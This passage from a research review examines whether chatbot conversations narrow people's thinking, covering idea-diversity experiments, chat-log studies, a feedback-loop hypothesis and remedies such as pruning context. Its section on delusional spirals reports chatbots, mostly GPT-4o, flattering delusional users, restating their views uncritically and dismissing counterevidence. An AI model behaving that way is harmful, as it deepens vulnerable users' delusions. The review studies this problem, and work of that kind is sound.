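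The methods ranked differently in a further experiment, in which 640 people invented products for British students that would cost less than £40. All first ideas were limited to 15 words. Final ideas were more varied with questions than with a single rewrite, by 0.39 standard deviations, and more varied still with suggestions, by 1.04 standard deviations over a single rewrite. Suggestions had seemed to narrow ideas about car parts, but they kept product ideas more varied than questions did. Ideas from the ordinary chatbot were also more varied than those from the questions, by about half a standard deviation. When the model took the lead over several steps instead of rewriting the idea once, the results did not differ significantly from those with questions.

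In both experiments, a single rewrite left a less varied collection of ideas than questions did. A review of 20 conversations per group in the car experiment suggests why. In the rewriting group, 90% of participants accepted the model's version without developing it further, while everyone in the question group added something substantial of their own. One participant proposed using car cameras for video calls, learned that they work in low light, and turned the idea into a security system.

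Participants may not mind the loss of variety. Experts in the car industry rated rewritten ideas 0.55 standard deviations better than those from people without AI, compared with 0.36 for ideas developed with questions. A person who wants one good idea may benefit from accepting the rewrite, but a company collecting a hundred ideas would get ideas that are more alike. The diversity measure compares different people's final ideas and doesn't count the options each person considered, so someone who weighed three alternatives and picked an ordinary one counts as less diverse than someone who submitted the first strange idea she had.

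Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, asked 194 people to list arguments for and against a familiar proposal, such as banning bottled water or requiring school uniforms. The participants then researched it with either a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini or a search engine, and listed arguments again. If chatbots narrow what individuals learn, the chatbot users should have listed fewer new arguments. They listed 2.77 on average, compared with 2.58 for the search users, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.55). The two groups also explained their own opinions equally well.

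This is useful evidence against a strong effect. Given the reported uncertainties, chatbot users might have learned anywhere from about 0.4 fewer arguments than search users to 0.8 more. But they spent about eight minutes on the task, compared with five and a half for search users, so they may have needed more time to learn the same amount.

The test could detect whether participants gained arguments but not whether they lost any. Yu and colleagues had planned to compare the total number of arguments before and after the conversation, but they counted only new ones because most participants did not repeat what they had already written. If the conversation had made someone stop taking an earlier argument seriously, their score would have stayed the same. Participants also sent only 3.11 prompts on average, which left little time for a conversation to narrow.

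A search engine may also be a poor baseline for testing whether chatbots narrow people's thinking. PsyPost's *Cognitive fixation from Google searches hurts a team's ability to innovate* reports that groups with internet access tended to produce less varied ideas than groups without it. If chatbots and search engines narrow thinking to a similar degree, comparing them would show no difference.

However, Yu and colleagues cite a series of experiments by Melumad and Yun, with 10,462 participants, in which people gained shallower knowledge from language models than from web searches. Both findings can be true, since a chatbot user can list as many arguments as a search user while understanding each less well.

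### Conversation length

Very few of these experiments can test whether breadth keeps shrinking as a conversation continues. None of the four chatbot experiments assigned people to conversations of different lengths. Batista and Griffiths gave everyone three rounds, and Maier and colleagues gave each group a fixed procedure or let people chat freely. In the debates and the search comparison, participants could continue as long as they liked once they met the minimum.

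None of the four experiments counted the ideas or explanations people were considering at each turn. Jiang and colleagues came closest, but they tracked opinions. Batista and Griffiths asked for a hypothesis and a rating in every round, which shows how sure people were of one rule but not which others they were considering. Of the experiments described earlier, only the one by Deng and colleagues counted categories after each new idea, and its human participants worked without a model.

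The conversations were also short. The median participant in the guessing game finished the whole study in 5.4 minutes, and most conversations in the search comparison were shorter than the shop owner's, which had twelve messages, six of them hers. Experiments this short can detect an early effect, such as a chatbot confirming someone's first guess, but they cannot show what happens when someone discusses the same problem with a chatbot for an afternoon or returns to it every evening for a month.

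## Records of real conversations

Some people talk to a chatbot for a whole afternoon or return to it every evening. Logs record these conversations, usually without a researcher setting the task or the number of rounds. But a log cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. The shop owner's log would show the conversation narrowing to prices, though she might have settled on prices just as quickly with pencil and paper. Users also choose how long to continue, so comparing long conversations with short ones risks survivorship bias.

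Most conversations in public collections are also short. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) reports that over 60% of the conversations in WildChat, and 67% of those in the similar collection LMSYS-Chat-1M, have only two turns, a message and a reply. Two turns are too few for a perspective to narrow gradually, so most studies of logs either select the longer conversations or follow the same person from one conversation to the next.

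### What users add to a request

*The Prompt Is Not the Query* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tracks what users ask for over the course of a conversation. It covers 670 English conversations from a private commercial collection and 7,463 conversations by 1,389 people from PRISM, a public dataset of chats between recruited participants and various models. Tannenbaum, who works for the AI-search company Aiso, used word lists to detect nine kinds of content in the users' messages: a budget, a place, a time, an intended use, a required feature, alternatives, a correction, a comparison, and a request for reasons or evidence. In an invented example, someone asks for a light laptop for travel, adds that it must cost no more than $900 and support Linux, then rejects one suggestion and asks which of the others is better.

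Some results suggest that requests keep growing. In the 187 commercial conversations with at least five user messages, the median user had used 25% of their eventual vocabulary after the first message, then 43%, 57%, 74% and 87% after the next four. This share has to rise, because it is measured against everything the user eventually wrote. But it rose by similar amounts with each message, so these users did not run out of new things to say after the first message or two. The last message still introduced a new kind of content in 17.9% of all the commercial conversations and 19.3% of those in PRISM.

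Other results suggest that users add most new kinds of content early in a conversation. Only 19.4% of follow-up messages in the commercial collection and 21.2% in PRISM added a kind of content that the user had not mentioned before. Among conversations with at least one such addition, the first came by the user's third message in 77.1% and 85.1% of cases, respectively. More than one follow-up added a new kind of content in only 11.0% and 7.1% of all conversations. The early concentration is partly automatic, because a conversation that ends after three user messages cannot have a first addition in the fourth.

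Neither pattern measures breadth directly. Each kind of content counts as new only once, so if the shop owner suggested the roadworks, then the weather and then the new competitor, these would count as at most one addition. A longer request can also allow fewer answers. The $900 limit adds information about the user but rules out most laptops, which narrows the answers for a good reason. A correction or a request for alternatives might widen the range of answers instead, but the overall count doesn't distinguish it from a budget.

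In 50.3% of the commercial conversations and 44.8% of those in PRISM, the user's last message left out at least one kind of content from earlier messages. The user may still have cared about that content, since someone who has given a budget once has no need to repeat it. The analysis also leaves out the model's messages, so it can't show whether a user who mentions a budget in her second message had planned to all along or did so because the model asked.

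### Habits of wording

In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied whether people's first few conversations with a chatbot shape how they address it later, a form of path dependence. They examined only the user's first message in each of about 140,000 conversations by 7,955 WildChat users. In these messages, they separated what the person wanted, such as a template for an email, from the words around it, such as "please" or "I need".

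The variety of tasks kept growing at a steady rate, while the variety of wordings soon levelled off. The researchers fitted curves to regular users and estimated that after 20 conversations, a person had brought about 14 kinds of task to the chatbot but used only three or four kinds of wording. Successive wordings by the same person also became more alike over time. This trend disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of each person's conversations, so it isn't just a result of having more messages to compare.

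The small number of wordings depends partly on what counts as a new one. Zhu and colleagues required a cosine distance of at least 0.125 from all the person's earlier wordings, but even the wordings of two different people were only about 0.156 apart on average, so a low count was likely. The contrast with tasks still held for thresholds between 0.075 and 0.175.

People also tended to reuse words from their early conversations. Those who wrote "please" in one of their first five conversations used it in 29% of their later ones, while everyone else used it in 2.5% of theirs. The ratio between these two rates ranged from 5.7 to 49.4 across the 13 words and phrases the researchers chose. It was only a little over 2 for the letter "b" and the comma, which the researchers used for comparison.

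A person who writes "please" in both the first week and the tenth may do so out of habit, or because the first week influenced the tenth. Zhu and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with a statistical model that gives each user a tendency to use a word. But whether someone used the word early on is also a fixed fact about that person, so the model cannot cleanly distinguish early influence from an existing habit. The researchers acknowledge that their data cannot establish causes.

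Zhu and colleagues also examined 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 when it became available on the site. Their first wordings with GPT-4 differed more from their last wordings with GPT-3.5 than those last wordings differed from each other. They interpret this as a return to exploration, but someone who swapped one fixed formula for another would produce the same result. Showing that variety had returned would require comparing the GPT-4 wordings with each other.

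They also found that people whose first few wordings varied more used the site for longer, by about 5% to 6% for each extra 0.01 in average distance. The users who remain in a log after a year therefore differed from the others in their first week, which matters for anyone using logs to study long-term change.

These findings are about how people word their requests, and someone who opens every conversation with "please help me" can still consider five explanations for a fall in sales. Each person's wordings became more alike, but different people's wordings stayed as far apart as they had been at the start.

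### More topics and more suggestions

Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) obtained much fuller records for *Bowling with ChatGPT* by asking people for their complete ChatGPT histories, which users have a right to request under European data protection law. They recruited 300 people who had each had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. The histories contain about 138,000 conversations with an average of six user messages each, compared with 2.6 for a sample of 300 equally committed WildChat users. The participants had also written most of their messages before they knew a researcher would read them.

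GPT-4o assigned each conversation a topic, and the researchers grouped these into 40 broad topics such as health, finance and programming. They calculated the entropy of each person's topics over time. It rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025. If they used natural logarithms, this is equivalent to going from 2.7 equally common topics to 5.5. People who talk to ChatGPT more often in a month usually cover more topics, so heavier use may account for some of the rise.

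Asking about many topics is different from considering many explanations for one question. In a single month, the shop owner might ask about her taxes, a sore knee, a birthday menu and the fall in her sales. Karnam and colleagues would record her use as broad even if price was the only explanation she ever discussed for the fall in sales. They would record narrow use for a doctoral student who asked only about one failed experiment, even if the student continued to consider six explanations for weeks.

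Their records also show who proposes the next step, which is more relevant to what happens within a question. They looked for replies that ended with a suggestion or a question, such as an offer to draft an announcement for the shop's sale, and checked whether the user took it up. In conversations with more than one exchange, users followed the model's lead in 18.3% of exchanges and ignored a suggestion in 24.6%. The rest contained no suggestion, so users accepted about 43% of the suggestions they received. Users accepted at least one suggestion in about 11% of conversations at the start of the period and almost 50% by the end, with a marked increase after the release of GPT-4o.

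This is one way a framing could change without anyone deciding to change it. If the owner accepts the offer of an announcement, the conversation stops examining why sales fell. But the steering label also covers useful questions, such as when a model asks "When did the roadworks begin?" and gets an answer. Longer conversations also give users more chances to accept a suggestion, and GPT-4o's steering labels matched human judgment only 75% of the time.

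### Diversity across a whole population

A population can become more alike even as each person takes up more topics. If five people each talk about a different topic, and later all five talk about the same three, each person covers three times as many topics, but the group covers three instead of five. *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, which is about the population as a whole, proposes that models learn opinions from people, repeat them with added authority to people, and then learn them again from what those people write.

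The formal version has one language model and many users, all estimating the same unknown quantity. In each round, every user takes a measurement that is correct on average but noisy, and also hears the model's estimate. The model bases that estimate partly on the users' earlier beliefs, but users treat it as independent evidence, so they count the same evidence repeatedly.

Whether this does lasting damage depends on three numbers. If there are n users, the model gives each user's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the model's opinion a weight of λ₂, then confidence grows by a factor of

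n × λ₁ × λ₂

each time it travels to the model and back. With 100 users and weights of 0.1 and 0.2, the factor is 2. New measurements add evidence at only a constant rate, so the doubling soon outweighs them, and the group becomes certain of whatever the first noisy measurements suggested. If the factor is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth. Above 1, the group almost never settles on the exact truth, though the theorem does not say how far off it will be. The paper also concedes that people may give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so a large n does not guarantee a large factor.

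The researchers looked for such a loop in WildChat, a record of real conversations that about 167,000 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over roughly a year. Language models extracted 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, and a clustering program arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the ends of the branches and broader groups nearer the root. The main analysis uses only concepts that come from users' messages and relate to morality, politics or religion.

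The paper's measure, lineage diversity, takes pairs of concepts and finds the smallest branch that contains both. If T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and B the number in that branch, the score is

1 − log(average of T/B) / log T

A score of 1 means that the concepts share only the root, and 0 means that they are all identical. In a tree of a million concepts, the score is 0.5 if every pair shares a branch of 1,000 concepts. But it is also 0.5 if 99% of pairs share only the root and the other 1% share a branch of ten, because those few close pairs dominate the average. A burst of messages about one election could therefore lower the score considerably, even if people discussed everything else as before.

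Over the whole period, the diversity of these moral, political and religious concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. When all concepts are included, diversity fell for both models.

The stronger evidence comes from the dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences, such as the seasons or the mix of users, change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on that date would point to the new version as the cause. On the main measure, the trend bent significantly downwards at all three switches in the data. The result for the last GPT-3.5 switch is fragile, because only two of the six ways of measuring diversity gave a significant decline and one pointed the other way.

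The researchers then checked whether individual users changed, focusing on the most active 1%. After adjustment for time, language and other differences, each switch was associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but the association was significant on only two. On the main measure, which covered 181 people, it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). In a separate exploratory analysis, diversity fell with continued use among heavy users and rose among light ones. The researchers suggest that light users who found the answers dull had left, and that newcomers were still discovering what the chatbot could do.

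Even a clear bend in the trend at every switch to a new version would support only part of the hypothesis. A new version may refuse more political questions or write better code, and people may respond within days by changing what they ask. The new version would then have caused the decline without feeding users' own opinions back to them. To confirm the feedback loop, researchers would have to show that the new version learned narrower opinions from people the old version had influenced, which nobody observed. The paper describes its evidence as early and the reason for the drops as still uncertain.

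Diversity fell among heavy WildChat users, while the range of topics grew among ChatGPT donors. These findings can both be true, because the WildChat data end in May 2024, just when the donors' topics began to spread, and the main WildChat measure covers only concepts about values. Someone could start asking ChatGPT about recipes and back pain while their political questions became more alike. Neither result shows whether an individual conversation narrowed, since one study pools concepts from many conversations and the other gives each conversation a single topic.

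### Conversations with delusions

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* and *The Dynamics of Delusion* examine delusional users' conversations that ran to hundreds or thousands of messages. The two studies use largely the same chat logs, which cover 19 people and about 390,000 messages. One participant believed he had found a way to travel faster than light, and another believed a chatbot was conscious and in torment. One participant took their own life while messaging the chatbot. Where the model is known, it was mostly GPT-4o.

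These people were not a random sample. Some volunteered through a survey on how chatbots might cause harm, some came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who feel that AI has harmed them, and journalists referred others. The researchers also excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, which is why all 19 cases involve delusions. The collection can't be used to estimate how often such conversations happen, because it doesn't include data on how many people had equally long conversations without harm.

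In these logs, the chatbots restated what the user had said to show understanding in 36.3% of their messages. This count excludes summaries that the user had asked for and replies that added substantial new content, so these passages repeated the user's view without testing it. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed great significance to the user or their ideas, for example by comparing the ideas to the discoveries of a genius. When one participant brought articles and other people's accounts as evidence that the chatbot was not conscious, the chatbot dismissed them.

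The true shares may well be lower. Gemini 3 Flash labelled the messages, and the researchers compared a sample with the majority verdict of three human raters. Among 280 randomly chosen messages, each checked for one of 28 labels, Gemini applied the label 49 times and the raters 25 times. The researchers also did not compare these conversations with ordinary ones, where a chatbot may restate the user's wishes just as often, for example when helping to plan a holiday.

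Conversations also continued for more than twice as long, on average, after either side expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. They tended to last longer after claims of grand significance too. Flattery may keep people talking, or people who are absorbed in a conversation may draw more flattery from the chatbot. In either case, very long conversations would contain more of these messages even if no conversation changed along the way.

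*The Dynamics of Delusion* estimates how much each delusional message raised the chance of later ones. The user and the chatbot can each influence both themselves and the other, so the model has four routes of influence. A message that endorses a delusion adds influence along two of these routes, one to its sender and one to the other speaker, and the influence on each route fades at a rate specific to that route. A route's half-life is the number of messages the affected speaker sends before this influence falls by half.

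| Influence | Half-life, in messages | Average increase in the odds of a delusional message | Messages for which raised influence persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on itself | 2.5 | 3.0 times | 17 |
| User on themselves | 2.4 | 1.5 times | 10 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.8 | 1.5 times | 9 |
| User on chatbot | 0.5 | 1.3 times | 4 |

The third column converts the paper's averages from a logarithmic scale. The values in the last column are longer than the half-lives because new delusional messages keep renewing the influence.

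Users had by far the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect was almost gone after two replies. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages was weaker at first but lasted much longer, and it was the largest of the four on average. In the simulated spirals described earlier, the chatbot responds only to the opinion the user has just voiced, but in the real logs, the chatbot's own earlier text seems to have done more to keep a delusion going. This fits the scripted tests in which models built on their own wrong answers.

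Some of this persistence may have other causes. The statistical model accounts for differences between participants but not between one participant's conversations. If someone discussed a cosmic theory in one chat and a shopping list in another, delusional replies would cluster in the first, and the model could attribute that clustering to the chatbot's influence on itself. The labels could also add to the apparent persistence, because Gemini was given the three preceding messages along with each one it judged. An experiment could determine the cause, but the researchers rightly considered it unethical to induce delusions in people.

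If the estimates are roughly right, the effect of a single delusional reply on the chatbot fades to about a quarter of its original size after five more replies. If the chatbot endorses the delusion in every reply, the effects add up to about four times that of a single reply and then level off, because by then each new reply adds only as much as has faded. An early message would therefore matter mainly by starting a run of similar ones, and an interruption of about ten replies could remove most of the accumulated influence. The logs cannot show whether the user would then consider other explanations, because the labels record only whether a message endorsed a delusion.

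## Changing what the model sees, is told and is trained to do

If a chatbot's own earlier messages help sustain a delusion, as appears from the logs, developers could edit the context, change the model's instructions or train it differently. Researchers have tried all of these, but they mostly measured whether answers became more accurate or more varied in style, not whether a lost alternative came back. In the shoe shop example, a remedy would restore alternatives if the model considered the roadworks again while the evidence still allowed for them. A better sale plan would not count, nor would a switch from considering only prices to considering only roadworks.

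### Removing the model's earlier replies

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answer users' messages from 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds, with different amounts of history. GPT-5 then judged each answer's quality and whether it stayed on topic, comparing it with the answer the same model gave after seeing the whole conversation. One of the researchers checked 80 of these verdicts and agreed with more than 90%.

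| What the model saw besides the new message | Models whose quality held up | Models that stayed on topic equally well |
|---|---|---|
| All user messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the previous message and reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| All user messages, but no replies | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The standard for holding up allowed a gap of up to 10 percentage points between the confidence intervals, so some of these models may have lost a little quality. Still, the models needed surprisingly little history, partly because 36.4% of the users' later messages made sense on their own. Summaries often worked better than the full replies. Models that saw the full replies tended to repeat themselves instead of addressing the new message.

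The replies in these histories came from whichever chatbot the user had talked to, so the models were mostly given replies written by another model. Huang and colleagues also tested each model with its own replies in the history, and removing those replies often made little difference to response quality.

Removing the models' earlier replies partly restored accuracy on maths problems that arrived in pieces, as in Laban and Hayashi's test, because the models could no longer build on details they had invented. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) reports a similar result for questions about videos. Deleting earlier replies raised the accuracy of all six models by 2.4 to 12.1 points, but this too recovered only part of the loss.

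The average benefit was small in a test that included newer models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, replaced every earlier model reply with the word "Acknowledged". Across five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, scores rose by an average of 2.7 points out of 100. The researchers then chose 237 conversations in which a model had done worse when the instruction came in pieces than when it came all at once, and replaced one reply at a time. At least one replacement helped in 63.7% of these conversations, although most replacements changed nothing, which suggests that a few replies cause much of the damage. The researchers tried about six replacements per conversation, and some would have helped just because the model got another chance to answer, but a check on one model found a gain beyond this effect.

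Huang and colleagues looked for such damage in 729 replies by GPT-5.2 and found that about 14% wrongly carried something over from earlier in the conversation. In one example, a user asked for a different method of plotting data, and the model kept a setting that belonged to the old method. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length in 96 of these cases, the problem disappeared in all of them, which suggests that the length of the context did not cause it. The perfect result is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because a model can't carry over a setting it has never seen.

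None of these tests counted alternatives, and the test on real conversations may have penalised them. GPT-5 had instructions to mark down tangents and drift from the topic. If a model with a shorter history had brought up the roadworks again at turn 12, while the owner was asking for a sale plan, it might have lost points.

### What a fresh start throws away

Suppose the shop owner copies her last message, a request for a finished plan for the sale, into a new chat. This removes the model's early remark about price rises, which may have anchored the old conversation. But it also removes her five explanations, and her request already assumes that prices are the problem, so the new conversation would start with an even narrower view than the old one ended with.

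Removing only the model's replies would keep her five explanations, because she wrote them, but also her later messages, most of which are about prices. It would delete any explanation the model contributed, such as the broken card reader in the earlier example. To benefit from a fresh start, she would have to go back to her original question and repeat the facts and every explanation not yet ruled out, including the model's.

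*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) provides evidence of this drawback. In one kind of task, good replies restated easily overlooked requirements, and the benefit disappeared when the researchers removed the content of those replies. In another kind, the models' own earlier replies were a major source of outdated information. Always deleting replies would therefore harm performance on the first kind of task and improve it on the second.

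A list of earlier hypotheses may be worth keeping even if the rest of the text is not. *One Hypothesis Is Not Enough* (2026) uses scripted three-turn dialogues in which each turn calls for a different explanation of the same observations. When the system had access to its earlier hypotheses, its answers matched the intended ones slightly better. On a biomedical dataset, the score rose from 0.892 to 0.910. But unlike the shop owner, the user in these dialogues asks for a new explanation every time.

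Telling a model to ignore the conversation history while leaving it in place may not remove its influence. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested this after a user had pressed a false claim on the model, in 14 combinations of models and question sets. An instruction to start afresh restored the model's normal answers in only 2 of the 14, and so did a message in which the user withdrew the claim. A neutral summary worked in 11. Deleting the history worked in all 14, but that result is less informative because it was almost guaranteed when the standard was how the model answered without that history. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) argues that a model can acknowledge new evidence and still answer from its old interpretation. If the shop owner wrote "forget about prices for a moment", the model might agree and still give advice shaped by the discussion of prices.

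Another compromise is to clear most of the history at regular intervals. Wan and colleagues tried this with models on multi-step tasks, such as finding a way through a maze. Whenever the history reached 12 rounds, they deleted all but the latest one. Qwen3-8B's average score across eight tasks rose from 54.4 with the full history to 68.9, and its maze score rose from 39 to 83. They attribute the gain to breaking the model's tendency to imitate its own earlier actions.

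Taking a new route in a maze does revive an alternative, at least in behaviour. But in a maze the model can see immediately that a route is blocked, whereas nothing in the shop conversation shows that prices might be the wrong explanation. Clearing the history also improved GPT-4o-mini's results only on average. Its score fell from 62.0 to 54.5 on household tasks and from 45.5 to 39.8 on online shopping.

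### Undoing one wrong conclusion

A more selective repair would find the step at which the model ruled out the right answer. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) introduces a method for this called Loci. It treats a conversation as a series of conclusions, each of which rules out some of what the user might want. If a traveller says "not before 6 p.m." and the model understands "before 6 p.m.", it rules out the right flight from then on, however well it handles the remaining messages.

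Loci starts work when the user rejects a proposal. It gives each remaining candidate x a probability b(x), based on how well x fits all the recorded conclusions while allowing for the possibility that some are wrong. The suspicion attached to conclusion i is then

cᵢ = Σ b(x), summed over every candidate x that conclusion i ruled out

Suppose the model has drawn three conclusions and then blamed the shop's prices for the fall in sales. The street stayed open, which ruled out the roadworks. Regular customers kept coming, which ruled out the new competitor and the weaker range. Sales fell on dry days too, which ruled out the weather. The owner then finds that items whose prices stayed the same sold just as badly, so she rejects that explanation. If the other four explanations are equally likely and the three conclusions equally reliable, the chance of being wrong is 1/4 for the first conclusion,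 1/2 for the second and 1/4 for the third. The model should therefore check first whether regular customers really kept coming.

If the suspicion is high enough, Loci deletes the conclusion without asking the user. If it is moderate, Loci has the model check with the user, and if it is low, Loci changes nothing. In a controlled test with many deliberate errors, Loci ranked a wrong conclusion first in 74.4% of failed conversations, against 62.8% for the best alternative method. In free conversations about four subjects, reaching the right answer after a failure took 46% to 79% fewer extra turns with Loci than with the best alternative.

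Loci comes closest of the changes to the context to restoring alternatives, because deleting a wrong conclusion brings back every candidate that only that conclusion had excluded. It also keeps the useful parts of the conversation. But it needs a complete list of candidates and a user who notices that something is wrong. In the original shop conversation, the owner accepted the sale plan, so Loci would never have started. She and the model had also stopped mentioning the roadworks without ever concluding that they were harmless, so there was no wrong conclusion to delete.

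### Instructions to look for counterexamples

Instructions can also change which evidence a model looks for. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had models play a version of Wason's number game. A model first sees three numbers that obey a hidden rule. It guesses the rule, proposes three new numbers as a test, learns whether they obey the rule and guesses again, for 45 turns. The researchers count eleven models, but three of them are Qwen3 models tested both with and without reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering.

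The first three numbers always fit at least four rules. For example, 97, 67, 37 fit "all prime", "contains a prime", "all positive" and "in falling order". Suppose the hidden rule is "all positive" and the model guesses "all prime". If it tries a compatible test, meaning numbers that fit its guess, such as 89, 61, 7, the answer is yes. But these numbers fit all four rules, so the answer rules none of them out. If it tries an incompatible test, such as 10, 8, 4, the answer is also yes, which disproves both rules about primes.

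Jhaveri and colleagues measure confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, by dividing the number of incompatible tests by the number of compatible ones, so a lower ratio means more bias. Wason calculated the same ratio for 29 people in his original study. It was 1.79 for those whose first announced rule was right and 0.24 for those whose first was wrong.

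The ratio is useful but imperfect, because a test compatible with the model's guess can also disprove it. For example, if the model guesses "contains a prime" and the hidden rule is "all prime", the test 7, 8, 9 fits the guess but gets the answer no. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this objection, which other psychologists raised against Wason, and reply that their hidden rules are generally broad. But some are narrow, such as "all cube numbers".

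Researchers tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. **Think-in-Opposites** tells the model to pick a feature of the example and test numbers with the opposite feature. If it picks the falling order of 97, 67, 37, it might test 37, 67, 97. These numbers also fit the hidden rule, so the order doesn't matter. **Dual-Goal** gives the model two rules to find. Numbers that obey the hidden rule are called DAX, and all others are called MED. A model that guesses DAX means "all prime" also needs an example of MED, so it might test 10, 8, 4. When it is told that these numbers are DAX too, it has to give up its guess.

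The next table gives simple averages of the study's results. Success means that the model guessed the right rule at least once during the game.

| Instruction | Success with reasoning traces | Ratio | Success without reasoning traces | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42% | 0.30 | 19% | 0.44 |
| Think-in-Opposites | 55% | 0.46 | 25% | 0.50 |
| Dual-Goal | 57% | 0.65 | 13% | 0.46 |

The paper's main result is that the two instructions raised success from 42% to 56%, on average, in models with reasoning traces. Without the traces, Think-in-Opposites helped a little and Dual-Goal slightly reduced success. A model that answers immediately may have no chance to work out what the opposite of its guess would be.

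Less biased testing also did not always lead to more success. With ordinary instructions, the models with reasoning traces had the lower ratio but found the rule more than twice as often. Dual-Goal raised their ratio much more than Think-in-Opposites did, yet their success was about the same. Some of the improvement may come from extra thinking, since Qwen3-8B wrote 1,716 tokens per turn with Think-in-Opposites, up from 1,088. Extra thinking cannot explain all of it, because the reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote less with the same instruction and still improved from 50% to 59%.

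This is one of the more encouraging results on whether models consider alternatives. A model succeeds in this game if it moves from a wrong first guess to the right rule, even if it later abandons that rule, so the instructions did lead models to new hypotheses. But the model names only one rule at a time, so the game cannot show whether it keeps several in mind. Under Dual-Goal, the model has to find two rules, but the second is just the negation of the first.

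The researchers also trained models to do this without the Think-in-Opposites instruction. They collected 72,000 test turns that a model had written with that instruction, then trained a model to produce the same turns under the ordinary one. A model trained on its own turns did about as well as it had with the Think-in-Opposites instruction. Qwen3-8B's success rate almost tripled when it was trained on turns from the larger Qwen3-32B.

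Some of the gains from training carried over to other tasks. In the Blicket test, which psychologists invented for children, a player has to find out which objects switch on a machine. The trained models did better than before, though not as well as untrained models that received the instruction. In another test, models had up to five more attempts at hard maths problems after learning that their answer was wrong. The trained Qwen3-8B solved 60% of the problems from a 2025 competition, compared with 33% for the untrained version. The larger model's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. A problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, including the first, so these scores don't isolate the ability to abandon a wrong approach.

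### Questions that separate rival diagnoses

In the *CLIMB* consultations, models asked mostly about the illness behind the opening complaint. A natural remedy is to give the model several candidate diagnoses and have it ask the questions that would best distinguish them. *MeDxAgent* (Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 4,421 written cases, with a simulated patient and up to 20 questions. After every answer, GPT-4o listed three possible diagnoses with a confidence score for each. The part of the system that chose the questions normally did not receive this list, but the researchers supplied it from turn 2, 5 or 10 onwards.

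| Version | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Basic system | 47.1% |
| Improved instructions | 51.7% |
| Improved instructions, separating questions from turn 2 | 34.7% |
| Improved instructions, separating questions from turn 5 | 50.4% |
| Improved instructions, separating questions from turn 10 | 52.8% |
| Complete system with four additional components | 57.4% |
| Full case in one message | 66.8% |

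The improved instructions had the model ask for the patient's age and sex first and plan for the number of questions left. Adding the separating questions to these instructions raised the score by only about 1 point when they began at turn 10, and lowered it by 17 points when they began at turn 2.

Sanghvi and colleagues attribute the harm to anchoring. After one or two answers, the three candidates are little more than guesses, and questions that distinguish between them can't reveal an illness missing from the list. This is plausible, but the accuracy scores are not a direct test of it. The system also ended a consultation as soon as its confidence in one diagnosis reached 95%, so asking such questions early may have raised its confidence too quickly and made it stop with less evidence.

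Two of the components show how hard it is to add alternatives usefully. One asked ten simulated doctors, nine of them specialists, for three diagnoses each. On its own, it lowered accuracy from 52.8% to 51.1%, because several doctors often named the same illness, which inflated the system's confidence and ended consultations early. The other looked for missing evidence, but mostly for evidence that would confirm the leading diagnosis. Both helped in the complete system, where removing either one lowered accuracy by about 2 points. The components seem to have corrected one another's weaknesses, although with GPT-4o alone they account for less than half of the 10-point gain over the basic system.

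The study cannot show whether the number of alternatives grew, because the list always had three entries. It does suggest that the timing of a remedy matters. The shop owner could first ask about everything that changed in the spring, and only then look for facts that distinguish the prices from the roadworks.

### Training a model to let go of an earlier answer

An instruction is only one influence among everything else in the context, whereas training changes how the model uses that context. Chen and colleagues designed a training method to reduce contextual inertia, a model's tendency to stick with its earlier reasoning. They first had GPT-4o compare each model's final answer with its previous one. The two were usually very similar, and equally so whether the conversation ended in a right answer or a wrong one. The models apparently kept their earlier reasoning without checking whether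 it was still sound.

GPT-4o also traced 70% to 90% of the wrong final answers to earlier replies. The researchers included only problems that the model usually solved when it received all the information at once. This removed errors caused by the problem's difficulty, so the share would probably be lower if harder problems were included.

The remedy uses the model's behaviour with the complete instruction as a reference. For each conversation, the model being trained writes several final answers. Each answer earns the reward

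R = Rᵥ + αRₛ

Rᵥ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Rₛ measures how likely the original model would have been to write this answer after reading the complete instruction. If that model would have given the answer's L tokens the probabilities p₁ to p_L, then

Rₛ = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L)

The weight α is 1 divided by the number of answers, so correctness counts more than likelihood. In the snowball problem, a model answers "three hours" if it forgets about the melting. This answer earns no points for correctness, and it also gets a low Rₛ because a model with all the facts would rarely write it.

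Chen and colleagues trained four small open models only on maths conversations, then tested them on maths and programming problems given in pieces, and on maths problems in which the user corrected wrong figures. Average accuracy rose from 51% to 63%. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, reached 60%, so most of the gain does not depend on the new reward. On programming problems alone, accuracy rose from 26% to 30% with the ordinary method and to 34% with the new one. The trained models still stayed close to their earlier reasoning when it had been good, but less often when it had been bad.

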